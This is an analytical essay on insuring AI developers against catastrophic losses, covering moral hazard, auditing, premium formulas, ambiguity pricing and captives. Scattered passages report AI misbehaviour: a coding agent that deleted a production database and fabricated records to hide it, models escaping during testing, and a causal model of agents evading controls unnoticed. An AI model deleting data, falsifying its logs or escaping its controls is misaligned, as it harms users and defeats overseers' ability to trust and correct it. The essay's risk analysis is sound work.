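| No insurance | $5 million | Yes |
| Full cover, same premium with or without the team | Nothing | No |
| $100 million retention, same premium either way | $1 million | No |
| $100 million retention, premium $4 million lower with the team | $5 million | Yes |

A retention gives the developer some reason to be careful, but in this example it would have to exceed $300 million to justify the team on its own. Coinsurance, which leaves the policyholder a fixed percentage of every loss, has much the same effect as a retention. A premium discount for having the team works better, but the insurer must be able to check that the team exists and does useful work.

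*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an undated memo, describes what moral hazard could look like at an AI laboratory. Staff might run shallower tests, try only obvious attacks on a model, or release more capable models sooner. They might also spend money on safeguards that are easy to show an insurer rather than on those that prevent the most harm.

Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to make similar distinctions between safeguards. One defence, CaMeL, keeps an agent's instructions separate from the data it reads, so instructions hidden in the data cannot control the agent. Other defences only scan for suspicious text, which an inventive attacker can disguise. An insurer would miss this difference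 if its questionnaire only covered whether an agent has protection against hidden instructions.

An insurer can also make safeguards a condition of cover. This gives the developer a strong reason to maintain them, but if the developer doesn't and the insurer refuses a claim, the victims may go unpaid. The memo recommends milder penalties, such as a higher retention or premium, when the developer breaks a technical requirement.

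### Checks during the policy year

A developer may release several models during a one-year policy, so an examination at the start soon goes out of date. Trout and colleagues suggest repeating tests about every quarter and auditing companies in two rounds, with time between them to fix faults. A company that did not fix them would pay more or lose its cover at renewal.

This takes a lot of work, so they hope model providers and cloud companies will eventually send insurers data automatically. An insurer could then see which model a customer uses, whether the safety filters are on, and how often the customer's agents move money or run code. Cyber insurers already have similar arrangements with cloud companies.

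Under this plan, Anthropic and OpenAI could report on their customers' use of AI, but they have no outside model provider to report on their own use. A cloud company could tell an insurer how much computing a developer rents, but might not know what the developer's agents are doing.

An insurer would probably need its own experts inside the laboratory. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases part of each premium on the inspections.

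Monitoring can help an insurer attract safer customers and make them more careful. Trout cites a US study in which drivers could let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted became 30 per cent safer. But drivers can improve how they brake and turn on every trip, while an AI developer gets far less practice at avoiding a catastrophe.

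### Learning from claims

After a data breach, many cyber insurers send lawyers, technicians and public relations advisers from a pre-approved list. AI insurers would also need people who can stop a misbehaving agent and return its software to a safe state.

A claims adjuster then investigates what happened and whether the policy covers it. Trout and colleagues would want the adjuster to have records of the agent's instructions, actions and, ideally, reasoning, and to examine managers' decisions, such as ignoring a warning from a test. They suggest that insurers require a standard report before settling large claims, so that other underwriters can learn from it.

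Trout and colleagues take their best example from anaesthesia. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, US insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims to work out what was going wrong. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25 per cent less for insurance. Patient deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances may explain some of the fall, but Trout and colleagues say the project is widely regarded as a major cause.

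Anaesthetists treated thousands of patients and faced enough claims to reveal patterns, but the handful of AI developers may have too few catastrophic claims to do so. Underwriters can also wait a year or more for useful lessons, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

### Pricing agents from records of their behaviour

An insurer can also tell customers apart by what their agents do. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, tried to price each task from a record of the agent's actions. They had no insurance claims data, so they simulated 25,000 tasks for four kinds of customer. They also used 1,000 real records of coding agents from the SWE-smith collection.

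Their program first sorts each action by type, such as reading a file, deleting data or moving money. It then scores the action on how hard it would be to undo, how much it could affect and three other factors. An action that cannot do lasting harm scores zero, whatever the other factors. The program combines these scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the expected claim, L:

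L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a loss, v is how clearly the agent caused it, and ρ is the share the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, C is the limit, and E is the average over possible losses. Suppose a task has a 2 per cent chance of a $200,000 loss, v is 0.8 and the customer keeps no share beyond a $20,000 deductible. With a $100,000 limit, the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × $100,000, or $1,600.

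In the simulation, an insurer that charged every user of the same product one price mispriced the risk by an average of $17,700 per task. Using the records to set prices cut the average error to $569. With a single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. When Xu and colleagues let customers leave, the low-risk ones left first and the price rose towards the cost of insuring the riskiest, as the theory of adverse selection predicts.

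The fall in the error is less impressive than it sounds because Xu and colleagues generated the "true" losses with their own rules, which use the same records and customer details as the new price. Experts who audited 300 of the resulting labels left 295 unchanged. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the labels but does not confirm the size of the losses. In a separate check on 5,000 real coding records, the score ranked a riskier run above a safer one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

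The records also helped prevent losses. On the 1,000 real coding records, the program called for a check whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost. This cut the estimated average loss in the worst 5 per cent of tasks by 72 per cent. The program checked 19 per cent of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers needed to check 51 per cent for the same protection. Accurate prices alone did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium pays for damage without preventing it.

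#### Why this may not work for catastrophes

Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions. They exclude agents that explore freely, improve themselves or create new goals, which are among those most likely to worry a developer's insurer. A failure that affects many customers at once would also need separate treatment.

An insurer also needs far more data when potential losses are large. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for how many records an insurer needs before it can rely on them to improve its prices. Under this formula, if the largest possible loss were ten times as big and nothing else changed, the insurer would need 10,000 times as many records.

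Catastrophes may also have different causes from everyday losses. A coding agent that deletes a database leaves an obviously dangerous action in its log, but an agent that escapes from a test might take hundreds of steps that each look harmless. The log could also be false. When Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in 2025, it also invented about 4,000 records to cover this up, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer that priced agents from their own logs would want copies that the agents could not change.

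### What went wrong in cyber insurance

Even if insurers could examine developers this carefully, they might not bother. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, base this worry on cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help that market grow. Officials hoped insurers would learn which defences worked and charge less to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue this mostly did not happen.

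Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully say it encrypted its data even if it had done it poorly. It could also say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts.

Insurers could not measure security well, so most based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Companies that spent more on security often paid no less for insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff add in a later post, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, that brokers and customers press insurers to keep assessments light. An insurer that demands a long inspection risks losing the customer to a less demanding competitor.

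Cyber insurers learned less from claims than they should have. The lawyers they supply after a breach sometimes do not want investigators to write down which safeguards failed, because victims could use the findings in court. This may save the policyholder money, but it deprives insurers of evidence about which safeguards work. A surge in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled.

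Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to make the same mistakes, because AI is even harder to assess and changes quickly. They would rather governments required companies to report AI accidents and carry out audits and tests before harm occurs.

### The case that insurers can still help

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders. He also thinks insurers can learn about AI more cheaply than they learned about nuclear power, because they can test a live AI system by attacking it.

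Trout largely concedes the point about lawyers. He says the only real remedy is for governments to require disclosure and clarify who is liable. Strict liability for certain catastrophes would give developers and their insurers less reason to hide evidence of carelessness.

#### What a crude premium can do

His most interesting reply is that even a crude premium can limit how much a company does. Suppose an insurer charges every developer 1 per cent of its revenue, however safe the developer is. A developer is considering a product that would bring in $100 million a year and make a profit of $800,000 before insurance. The product would add $1 million to its premium, so the developer drops it. The premium gives the developer no reason to make the product safer, but it reduces the number of products that could cause harm.

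It would also stop a safe product with the same profit. Premiums of around $160 million, as in the earlier examples, would hardly slow a developer with Anthropic's revenue.

Revenue is also a poor measure of some of the most dangerous activity. Testing an unreleased model brings in no money, so a premium based on revenue would have given OpenAI no reason to run fewer of the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A charge based on computing power might have, though it would also discourage useful safety tests.

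#### Evidence on policyholders

Trout and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that cyber insurers reduce harm. The best 25 per cent of large US cyber insurers consistently pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the rest, and the gap between the best and worst 25 per cent widened during the ransomware surge. In a survey of German businesses, losses at insured companies rose by about 70 per cent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 per cent.

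Neither result shows whether insurers make their customers safer, because both could come from picking customers well. An insurer that turns away careless companies will pay fewer claims even if it makes nobody safer. In Germany, the companies that bought insurance may have been improving their security anyway.

Trout cites studies in which insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but some studies found that insured companies did worse on small, frequent pollution. The Texas drilling law is particularly useful evidence because it required companies to insure, so the results don't depend on careful companies choosing to buy insurance. However, those insurers could look at each driller's safety record, and an insurer could learn little from the record of an AI developer that had never had a disaster.

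### What would decide between them

Schwarcz and Wolff's argument depends heavily on whether premiums reward safety. Researchers could test this by asking insurers to quote for the same AI company with and without a particular safeguard. If the price hardly changed, Schwarcz and Wolff would be right that premiums do little to reward safety, though Trout could still be right that premiums limit activity. Researchers could test Trout's claim by checking whether companies run fewer agents or release fewer products when their premiums rise for reasons unrelated to their own safety.

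A study of whether insurers make their customers safer would have to separate that effect from the selection of customers who were already safer. An insurer could offer free audits to half of its applicants, chosen at random, and let an outside group count accidents in both halves. The same method could show whether AIUC-1 certificates prevent losses or mostly identify companies that were already careful.

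Researchers running an experiment of this kind would have to study leading developers' precautions rather than count catastrophes, because there are too few such developers and, so far, no catastrophes. OpenAI's next insurance renewal could be informative if the details became public. Its insurers might inspect the test environment and demand better isolation, as Trout would hope, or they might send a longer questionnaire, exclude harm caused by escaped agents and raise the premium.

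## How a premium for a catastrophic AI loss is set

An underwriter who agrees to insure a developer must then set a premium. A car insurer spends most of its premiums on claims, which it can predict well when it covers a million drivers. An insurer of very rare disasters pays no claims in most years, and most of its premiums can go to the investors whose money it would need if a disaster happened.

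### The parts of a premium

In a competitive market, an insurer has to recover all its costs through the premium. Harrington, Danzon and Epstein (2008), in *"Crises" in medical malpractice insurance*, list these as expected claims, the expenses of selling policies and settling claims, taxes, and the cost of holding capital. An insurer that doubts its own estimate of the risk may also charge extra for the ambiguity. If a disaster would either use up a layer completely or not reach it, the yearly premium is

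P = pL + X + cK + A

- pL is the expected loss: the yearly chance of a disaster, p, multiplied by the limit, L.
- X is expenses, such as the broker's commission, the underwriter's examination and the cost of settling claims.
- cK is the capital charge. K is the capital the insurer holds against the layer, and c is the yearly return investors require on it, beyond what the money earns in safe bonds.
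- A is the addition for ambiguity.

Take a $1 billion layer with a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a disaster that uses all of it. The expected loss is $5 million. If the insurer holds capital equal to the whole limit and investors require 8 per cent on it, the capital charge is $80 million. The premium is then $85 million before expenses and any addition for ambiguity, a rate on line of 8.5 per cent. The table shows how the premium changes with the chance of a disaster and the amount of capital:

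| Yearly chance of a full loss | Expected loss | Premium with $1 billion of capital | Premium with $250 million of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | $1 million | $81 million (8.1 per cent) | $21 million (2.1 per cent) |
| 0.5 per cent | $5 million | $85 million (8.5 per cent) | $25 million (2.5 per cent) |
| 2 per cent | $20 million | $100 million (10 per cent) | $40 million (4 per cent) |

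If the insurer holds the full $1 billion in capital, making the disaster twenty times as likely raises the premium by less than a quarter. Cutting the capital to $250 million lowers the premium by at least 60 per cent. Raising the estimated chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent adds $4 million to the annual premium, while holding $250 million instead of $1 billion reduces it by $60 million.

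This also makes the premium a weaker reward for safety. A developer that halved its chance of disaster from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent would deserve a discount of only $2.5 million on its $85 million premium. Safety reports change nuclear premiums by at most about 40 per cent. A discount of that size would be $34 million here, and the insurer could afford it only if it could also hold much less capital for a safer developer.

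Expenses would add to all these figures. If commissions and other costs took 15 per cent of the premium, the $85 million would become $100 million. The insurer can also count the premium itself towards the $1 billion, so investors need to supply a little less. On its own, this lowers the $85 million to about $79 million.

### How much capital the insurer needs

An insurer that sold only this layer would need to hold the whole $1 billion to be sure it could pay a full loss. An insurer with ten unrelated layers of the same size and risk could hold $2.5 billion, a quarter of their combined limits. That would cover two full losses in one year, and three in one year would happen only about once in 70,000 years. The insurer would need more capital if one AI failure could hit all ten layers together, and if it was unsure whether they were related, it might hold the full $10 billion.

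Late claims raise the capital charge because the insurer has to hold capital for longer. Harrington and colleagues report that US medical malpractice policies covering injuries during the policy year still had roughly a third of their losses unpaid five years later, compared with about 15 per cent for policies covering claims made during the year. If our insurer had to keep $200 million in reserve for five extra years, investors would want another $80 million, which would double the capital charge. An insurer of AI catastrophes would therefore probably prefer to cover claims made during the year, as most malpractice insurers did by the 1990s.

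Other formulas replace the capital charge with a measure of how bad the worst outcomes are. Xu and colleagues, who price individual tasks by AI agents, use

P = (1 + θ) × E(L) + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

E(L) is the expected claim, and CVaR₉₅ is the average claim in the worst 5 per cent of cases. The insurer chooses θ and λ. With θ at zero and λ at 0.8, the formula also gives $85 million for our layer, because a 0.5 per cent chance of losing $1 billion makes the average over the worst 5 per cent $100 million. If the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, that average falls to $20 million and the premium to $17 million, although the insurer still needs $1 billion to pay a claim. The formula is reasonable for a loss such as a deleted database, but for a catastrophe much rarer than one year in twenty, it can leave the insurer with far too little to pay its investors.

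The amount of capital insurers must hold could determine whether a developer buys insurance. In the earlier example, cover for a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion claim was worth $180 million a year to a developer. Expected claims would take $100 million of that, leaving $80 million, enough to pay investors 8 per cent on $1 billion of capital. The developer would therefore buy cover only if insurers could hold a tenth of the policy limit or less as capital. If they held the full limit, the premium would be $900 million.

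### The rates insurers have mentioned

There are few public figures to compare with these. Trout gives rough rates on line for three kinds of cover:

| Cover | Rate on line |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic AI liability, limit of a few hundred million dollars | About 6 to 10 per cent |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3 to 3 per cent |
| Typical cyber insurance | 0.05 to 0.5 per cent |

The AI rates come from conversations with insurers about what they might charge if a law required developers to insure against disasters that policies usually exclude. They are not quotes for a real developer. At those rates, a policy with a $300 million limit would cost between $18 million and $30 million a year. Trout expects insurers to stop selling policies if the limit goes much above $500 million. Without a legal requirement to insure, he expects them to refuse cover, charge more than 10 per cent of the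 limit, or exclude so much that the policy is worth little.

A premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit covers the cost of holding capital as well as the expected loss, so it does not imply that the insurer expects a disaster every 10 to 17 years. An insurer that held capital equal to the full limit, at a cost of 8 per cent a year, would charge between 8.1 and 10 per cent for any annual chance of disaster between 0.1 and 2 per cent. The insurers Trout spoke to could therefore disagree widely about the danger of AI and still name similar prices.

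The AI rates are between 12 and 200 times those for typical cyber insurance, and capital probably explains much of the difference. Even if an insurer had no claims or expenses, a cyber premium of 0.5 per cent of the limit would earn investors 8 per cent only on capital equal to a sixteenth of the limit. Cyber insurers can operate with so little capital because they have thousands of customers, who rarely all claim at once, and most claims use only part of a limit. Trout notes that very large and complex cyber policies occasionally cost about ten times the typical rate, so the most expensive are close to the AI rates.

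At 6 per cent, $10 billion of cover would cost $600 million a year, more than three times what it was worth to the developer in the example. Developers and insurers could both behave sensibly and still not agree on a price.

### Estimating the chance without past losses

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling policies with low limits and learning the risk from claims. Trout adds that some may charge too little on purpose, to win customers and collect data faster than their rivals. This works poorly for catastrophes, because the first claim could use up the whole limit, so insurers have to rely on scenarios, models of how a disaster would happen, and expert judgment.

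A scenario describes one disaster and estimates its cost. Trout collects seven such estimates for cyber catastrophes, which vary widely because they measure different things. Two estimates of insured losses in the United States are fairly close, at $23.8 billion for a set of scenarios in 2019 and $30 billion in 2023 for a loss that insurers should expect to see exceeded once in 250 years. Two others, for total US economic losses over five years, are above $1 trillion. Even a good scenario usually gives only the size of the loss, so the insurer still needs to estimate how often it would happen.

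A causal model breaks the disaster into steps and estimates each one. With invented numbers, an insurer might reason as follows about AI agents that escape from a developer's tests:

- Agents seriously escape the developer's controls twice a year.
- In 5 per cent of escapes, nobody notices in time to prevent major damage.
- In 10 per cent of those cases, the damage is large enough to use the whole layer.
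- In half of those, a court makes the developer pay.

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.005, or a 0.5 per cent chance each year. The insurer can estimate the first number from the developer's incident log, the second from tests of the developer's monitoring, the third from past cyberattacks and the fourth from lawyers' opinions. Scores from the performance evaluations that Trout and colleagues recommend would help mainly with the first two estimates.

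Small errors in the four numbers also multiply. If all four were double their true values, the true chance would be about 0.03 per cent, and if all four were half their true values, it would be 8 per cent. The model also leaves out disasters that begin in a way nobody thought of. For example, a customer might use the developer's AI to cause the damage, even if the developer's own agents never escaped.

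Experts can supply estimates where no loss records exist. CyberCube and the reinsurer Munich Re surveyed 93 cybersecurity professionals about attacks and outages that could hit many companies together. According to Actuarial Post's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk*, the professionals thought widespread malware and severe cloud outages were realistic possibilities, and they judged how well various defences would work. They had seen smaller attacks and outages, but experts on AI catastrophes have much less experience to draw on. If those experts have all read the same few papers, surveying 93 of them may be little more informative than surveying a handful.

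An insurer also has to combine expert estimates that differ. If one expert puts the annual chance of a loss at 0.5 per cent and an equally credible one puts it at 2 per cent, the ordinary average is 1.25 per cent. The geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 1 per cent. The ordinary average gives the right expected loss, although researchers often prefer the geometric mean for small probabilities. On a $1 billion layer, the difference in expected loss is $2.5 million a year.

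### What underwriters charge when they are unsure

Surveys of insurance professionals give some idea of the addition for ambiguity. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, asked underwriters to price cover for an underground storage tank that might leak toxic chemicals. The best estimate was always a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. They varied how certain the experts were:

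| What the underwriters were told | Average premium |
|---|---|
| Experts agree on the chance and on the size of the loss | $17,500 |
| Experts agree on the chance, but the loss could be anything up to $2 million | $24,400 |
| Experts disagree widely about the chance, but agree on the loss | $27,000 |
| Both are uncertain | $32,300 |

In a study by Kunreuther and colleagues, underwriters raised the premium by 54 per cent when only the chance of a loss was ambiguous, and by 85 per cent when its size was uncertain too. They were supposed to leave out expenses and profit, yet they charged well above the expected loss even when they knew the risk. The researchers suggest that the underwriters were thinking about the insurer's other policies and its risk of insolvency, so the figures may already include some of the capital charge.

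Actuaries, who calculate the basic premium before an underwriter sets the final one, reacted more strongly. One question concerned a warranty on 100,000 computer parts, all of which would fail together or not at all. The median actuary offered $82 of cover for each dollar of premium when the chance of failure was a known 1 per cent, but only $9 when that chance was ambiguous. The lower offer would be a fair price only if the chance were about 11 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, ambiguity halved the cover, from $8 to $4. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989), an earlier paper by two of the researchers, Hogarth and Kunreuther, also found that ambiguity mattered most when losses were unlikely. Ambiguity is therefore likely to raise the premium sharply for a developer that wants cover against a very rare disaster.

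Reinsurers also charged more for ambiguity. In interviews, they said they would usually cover an unfamiliar risk, or one that experts disagreed about, at a higher price. But they tended to decline at any price if they suspected that somebody was withholding important information. A developer might therefore gain more by opening its incident logs than by finding experts who agree.

These surveys are far from perfect. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version of the warranty question, and just 9 per cent of the reinsurers replied. The respondents were also not competing for a customer or risking money.

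Later studies found the same pattern, though its strength varied. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007), 78 French actuaries charged more when the probability of a loss was ambiguous, and they charged more when experts contradicted each other than when experts agreed on a range. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011), 80 US insurance professionals priced cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires using estimates from two modelling firms. Either both firms put the probability at 1 per cent, both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 per cent, or one said 0.5 per cent and the other 2 per cent. Compared with the agreed 1 per cent, average premiums were 25 per cent higher for the shared range and 30 per cent higher for the disagreement.

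I don't think those averages show much aversion to ambiguity. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 per cent is 1.25 per cent, so an insurer indifferent to ambiguity should also have charged 25 per cent more. Cabantous and colleagues adjusted for this in a second test and still found aversion, but they used an expected loss of $1,125 per house rather than the $1,250 the ordinary average gives. The medians are better evidence of aversion because they rose by 50 to 92.5 per cent.

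Professional training does not seem to remove the dislike of unknown probabilities. In *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else*, Bosetti describes an experiment in which 84 actuaries avoided unknown probabilities as much as 125 students did, although the actuaries were better at complicated calculations. The experiment measured preferences between bets, so it gives no figure for premiums.

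If we apply these results to the $5 million expected loss on our layer, A is about $1.3 million with the lowest averages from 2011, $2.7 million with the tank premiums, and $40 million with the actuaries' warranty prices. Ambiguity could add more to the premium by making the insurer hold more capital. If an insurer held the full $1 billion instead of $250 million because it did not trust its model, the premium would rise by $60 million.

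### When the cheapest insurer wins

Competition can instead push prices down. Suppose the true chance of a full loss on the $1 billion layer is 0.5 per cent, and five insurers estimate it at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 per cent. Each holds $250 million of capital, so they quote $21 million, $23 million, $25 million, $27 million and $29 million. Their estimates are right on average, but the developer buys the cheapest policy, which comes from the insurer that most underestimated the risk. That insurer charges $21 million for cover that costs $25 million to provide. This is the winner's curse, which can also affect developers racing to release a model.

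A careful insurer can correct for the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) explains that a bidder needs to work out what the contract is worth given that it has won, which is usually less than the bidder first thought. In the example, each insurer should assume that its own estimate is the lowest of the five and add 0.4 percentage points to it. The lowest quote would then be $25 million, which is the right price. But according to a presentation at the Society of Actuaries in Ireland (2019), most pricing models allow for the curse only implicitly.

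The winner's curse is worse for an insurer whose rivals are better informed. *Competing under Information Heterogeneity* (Cosconati, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studies car insurance in Italy, where insurers must accept every driver. Insurers with less precise estimates of risk tended to attract more of the dangerous drivers, because better-informed rivals charged those drivers more. In a simulation for new customers in Rome, giving every insurer access to all insurers' combined estimates lowered average premiums by 21.6 per cent. Giving them perfect knowledge of each driver's risk lowered premiums by 25.7 per cent.

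AI insurers could pool their estimates in the same way, and an insurer without experts inside a laboratory would probably benefit most. But Italian insurers dealt with more than 4 million claims in 2018 alone, while AI insurers would mostly be pooling guesses, whose average can still be badly wrong.

#### Insurers that charge too little on purpose

An insurer can charge a low price without making a mistake, because it cannot lose more than its capital. Suppose it has $200 million of capital and has promised to pay up to $1 billion. Its owners would treat the expected loss on our layer as $1 million instead of $5 million and pay $16 million for capital, so they could profitably charge $17 million. An insurer that held capital for the full $1 billion would need to charge $85 million. Regulators try to prevent this, and a sensible developer would ask whether the cheap insurer could pay, but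 a developer that only needed a certificate to show its customers might not.

Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, tested whether insurers charged too little because they had weak incentives to stay solvent or because poor information exposed them to the winner's curse. They studied US general liability insurance from 1980 to 1982, just before premiums rose sharply. They could not observe prices, so they measured how much each insurer later had to raise its estimate of the claims. Faster-growing insurers generally had to raise their estimates more, which suggests that they had won business by underpricing. Inexperienced insurers did not consistently have larger increases, although they should have if poor information were the cause. Insurers that passed more of their liabilities to reinsurers did have larger increases, and mutuals, which have less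 reason to gamble, generally had smaller ones. Harrington and Danzon concluded that the evidence fitted weak incentives to stay solvent but not the winner's curse.

The later study of medical malpractice insurance also found that fast-growing insurers had underestimated their claims. Underpricing was probably more common among insurers that did not specialise in malpractice, which may have been badly informed, reckless or both. Doctors had cheap cover in the late 1990s, but in 2003 the typical state's premiums rose by 17 to 18 per cent after inflation. By then the largest malpractice insurer had announced that it was leaving the market. An AI developer that found surprisingly cheap catastrophe cover might likewise lose it after a few years.

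### How insurers have priced other new catastrophes

Trout reviews four earlier risks and concludes that insurers price recognised dangers fairly well, even with little data, but fail badly on dangers they have not thought of. He adds that governments and markets did no better at foreseeing the attacks of 2001 or the long lockdowns of 2020. His main measure is the loss ratio, or claims as a percentage of premiums. Insurers typically aim for 40 to 60 per cent, and a ratio above 90 per cent means they charged too little or had bad luck.

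| Risk | What insurers had recognised | What happened | What limited their losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, 2017 | Attacks that spread between companies | Loss ratio of 32.4 per cent; stable premiums until 2019 | Low limits and exclusions for catastrophes |
| Ransomware, 2020–21 | Ransomware, but not its rapid growth | Much higher loss ratios, then much higher premiums | Low limits, and yearly renewals at new prices |
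| COVID-19, life insurance | Pandemics, which they modelled from past epidemics | Insurers coped fairly well | Capital held for pandemics |
| COVID-19, business interruption | Pandemics in general, but not long lockdowns | Heavy losses | Exclusions, some of which failed in court |
| Nuclear accidents | Damage to a reactor's core | Profitable for decades | Limits that have barely grown since 1957, after inflation |
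| Terrorism, 2001 | Smaller attacks | $32.5 billion in insured losses | Very little, as ordinary policies included terrorism at no extra cost |

#### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers' 2017 loss ratio is less impressive than it looks because property insurers paid for much of the damage from the NotPetya attack. The attack cost insurers about $3 billion, much of it through silent cover, meaning claims on policies that were never meant to cover cyberattacks. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance and settled only in 2024, after a long dispute over whether the attack was an act of war. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 is better evidence for Trout. It cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports found no large rise in cyber premiums.

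Trout blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 on COVID-19, because criminals exploited the sudden move to working from home, so he counts them as a failure to foresee a pandemic rather than a failure to price cyber risk. I think this is too generous. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware from 2019, before the pandemic, and the WannaCry ransomware attack happened in 2017. Insurers knew about the danger and still charged far too little for it. In Airmic's *The Harsh Market, with a focus on cyber* (2021), a survey by the British association for corporate risk managers, every cyber claim that members reported came from ransomware, and some premiums had risen by 400 per cent. Insurers could correct the mistake quickly because they had many moderate claims to learn from, which they would not have with a catastrophe.

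#### Nuclear power

Trout's strongest example is nuclear insurance. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The US government's main study at the time had estimated once every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

But here too, a premium is a poor guide to how likely the insurer thinks a disaster is, because it also includes the cost of capital and an addition for ambiguity. If the 1981 study did not fully remove these, some of what looks like the insurers' foresight was only these extra charges. The insurers may still have been wiser than the government to charge so much.

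#### COVID-19 and terrorism

Insurers were better prepared for COVID-19 in some lines of business than in others. Life insurers had modelled pandemics because pandemics obviously kill policyholders. Many business interruption insurers thought their wording excluded the risk, and had not considered what would happen if governments closed whole economies for months. AI could divide insurers in the same way, with specialists carefully pricing an AI developer's policy while their colleagues ignore AI risk in thousands of ordinary policies.

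Terrorism fits Trout's distinction less neatly. Attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars had already happened in the United States and elsewhere, and US insurers had barely reacted. They knew about terrorism but had not imagined an attack on the scale of the 2001 attacks, and they charged nothing for the risk. After those attacks, the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

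#### What the record implies for AI

A fair test would sort risks into recognised and unrecognised before any disaster and then compare the results. Trout's cases were not sorted this way, and after a disaster it is easy to decide that insurers had not recognised the risk. Profits are also weak evidence that insurers have priced rare losses correctly. An insurer that sold our $1 billion layer for $1 million a year, a fifth of the expected loss, would still have a 95 per cent chance of making money over ten years. Nuclear and cyber insurers have profited from the part of a catastrophic risk they agreed to carry, but they carried little of the largest losses, so their profits do not show how well they would have priced those.

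Insurers now recognise the general risk of AI catastrophes, and Trout described a model escaping during testing a year before the Hugging Face break-in. If he is right, this awareness should help insurers set a tolerable price. But they can also exclude a danger they recognise. Before 2000, when people feared that computers would fail at the change of date, insurers widely excluded the resulting losses and pressed customers to fix their software.

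Most AI risk is still insured through silent cover, meaning policies that do not mention AI, and insurers charge little or nothing extra for it, as they did for terrorism before 2001. They may therefore be charging too much for the few policies that name AI catastrophes and too little for the many that are silent. After a first disaster, insurers would probably correct the underpricing very quickly, and developers that had relied on silent cover could lose it at their next renewal.

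## Who could carry the largest losses, and whether cover should be compulsory

Trout expects insurers to stop selling a developer catastrophe cover once the limit goes much above $500 million. For larger losses, a developer could rely on its own money, rival developers, insurers acting together, investors in financial markets, or the government. The options differ in who pays, when, and how they affect a developer's reasons to be careful:

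| Arrangement | Who pays for a disaster | When they provide the money | Possible amount | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive | The developer that caused it | Before | Whatever the developer sets aside | Almost none |
| Mutual | All the member developers | Before, and perhaps again afterwards | Billions, if members contribute enough | Members have reason to check each other |
| Pool of insurers | Many insurers | Before, as capital | Perhaps billions | Depends on inspections |
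| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Before, as collateral | $350 million to $500 million at first | Weak, unless the price depends on safety |
| Shared liability | Rival developers | After | Whatever the rivals can pay | Rivals have reason to watch each other |
| Government cover | Taxpayers, unless developers pay fees | Usually after | Whatever the law sets | Weak, unless fees depend on risk |

### Captives

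Suppose a developer moves $1 billion into a captive, its own insurance company, and then owes $1 billion after an accident. The captive pays, but the group is $1 billion poorer, just as it would have been without a captive. Outside money covers the loss only if the captive has bought reinsurance. Captives can deal with reinsurers directly, which is one of their attractions, but reinsurers would have the same doubts about AI as other insurers.

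A captive insurer can still help victims if regulators stop its parent company, the AI developer, from taking the money back. That restriction would matter most at a start-up that might otherwise spend the money on computing. The captive would do little for safety, because its managers work for the developer and are unlikely to refuse cover over careless testing.

### Mutuals and pools

In a mutual, developers would insure each other. Suppose five of them put in $400 million each. If one caused a $2 billion loss, its own contribution would cover a fifth and its rivals' contributions the rest. The fund would then be empty, so it couldn't cover losses from a second disaster unless the members had promised to pay more.

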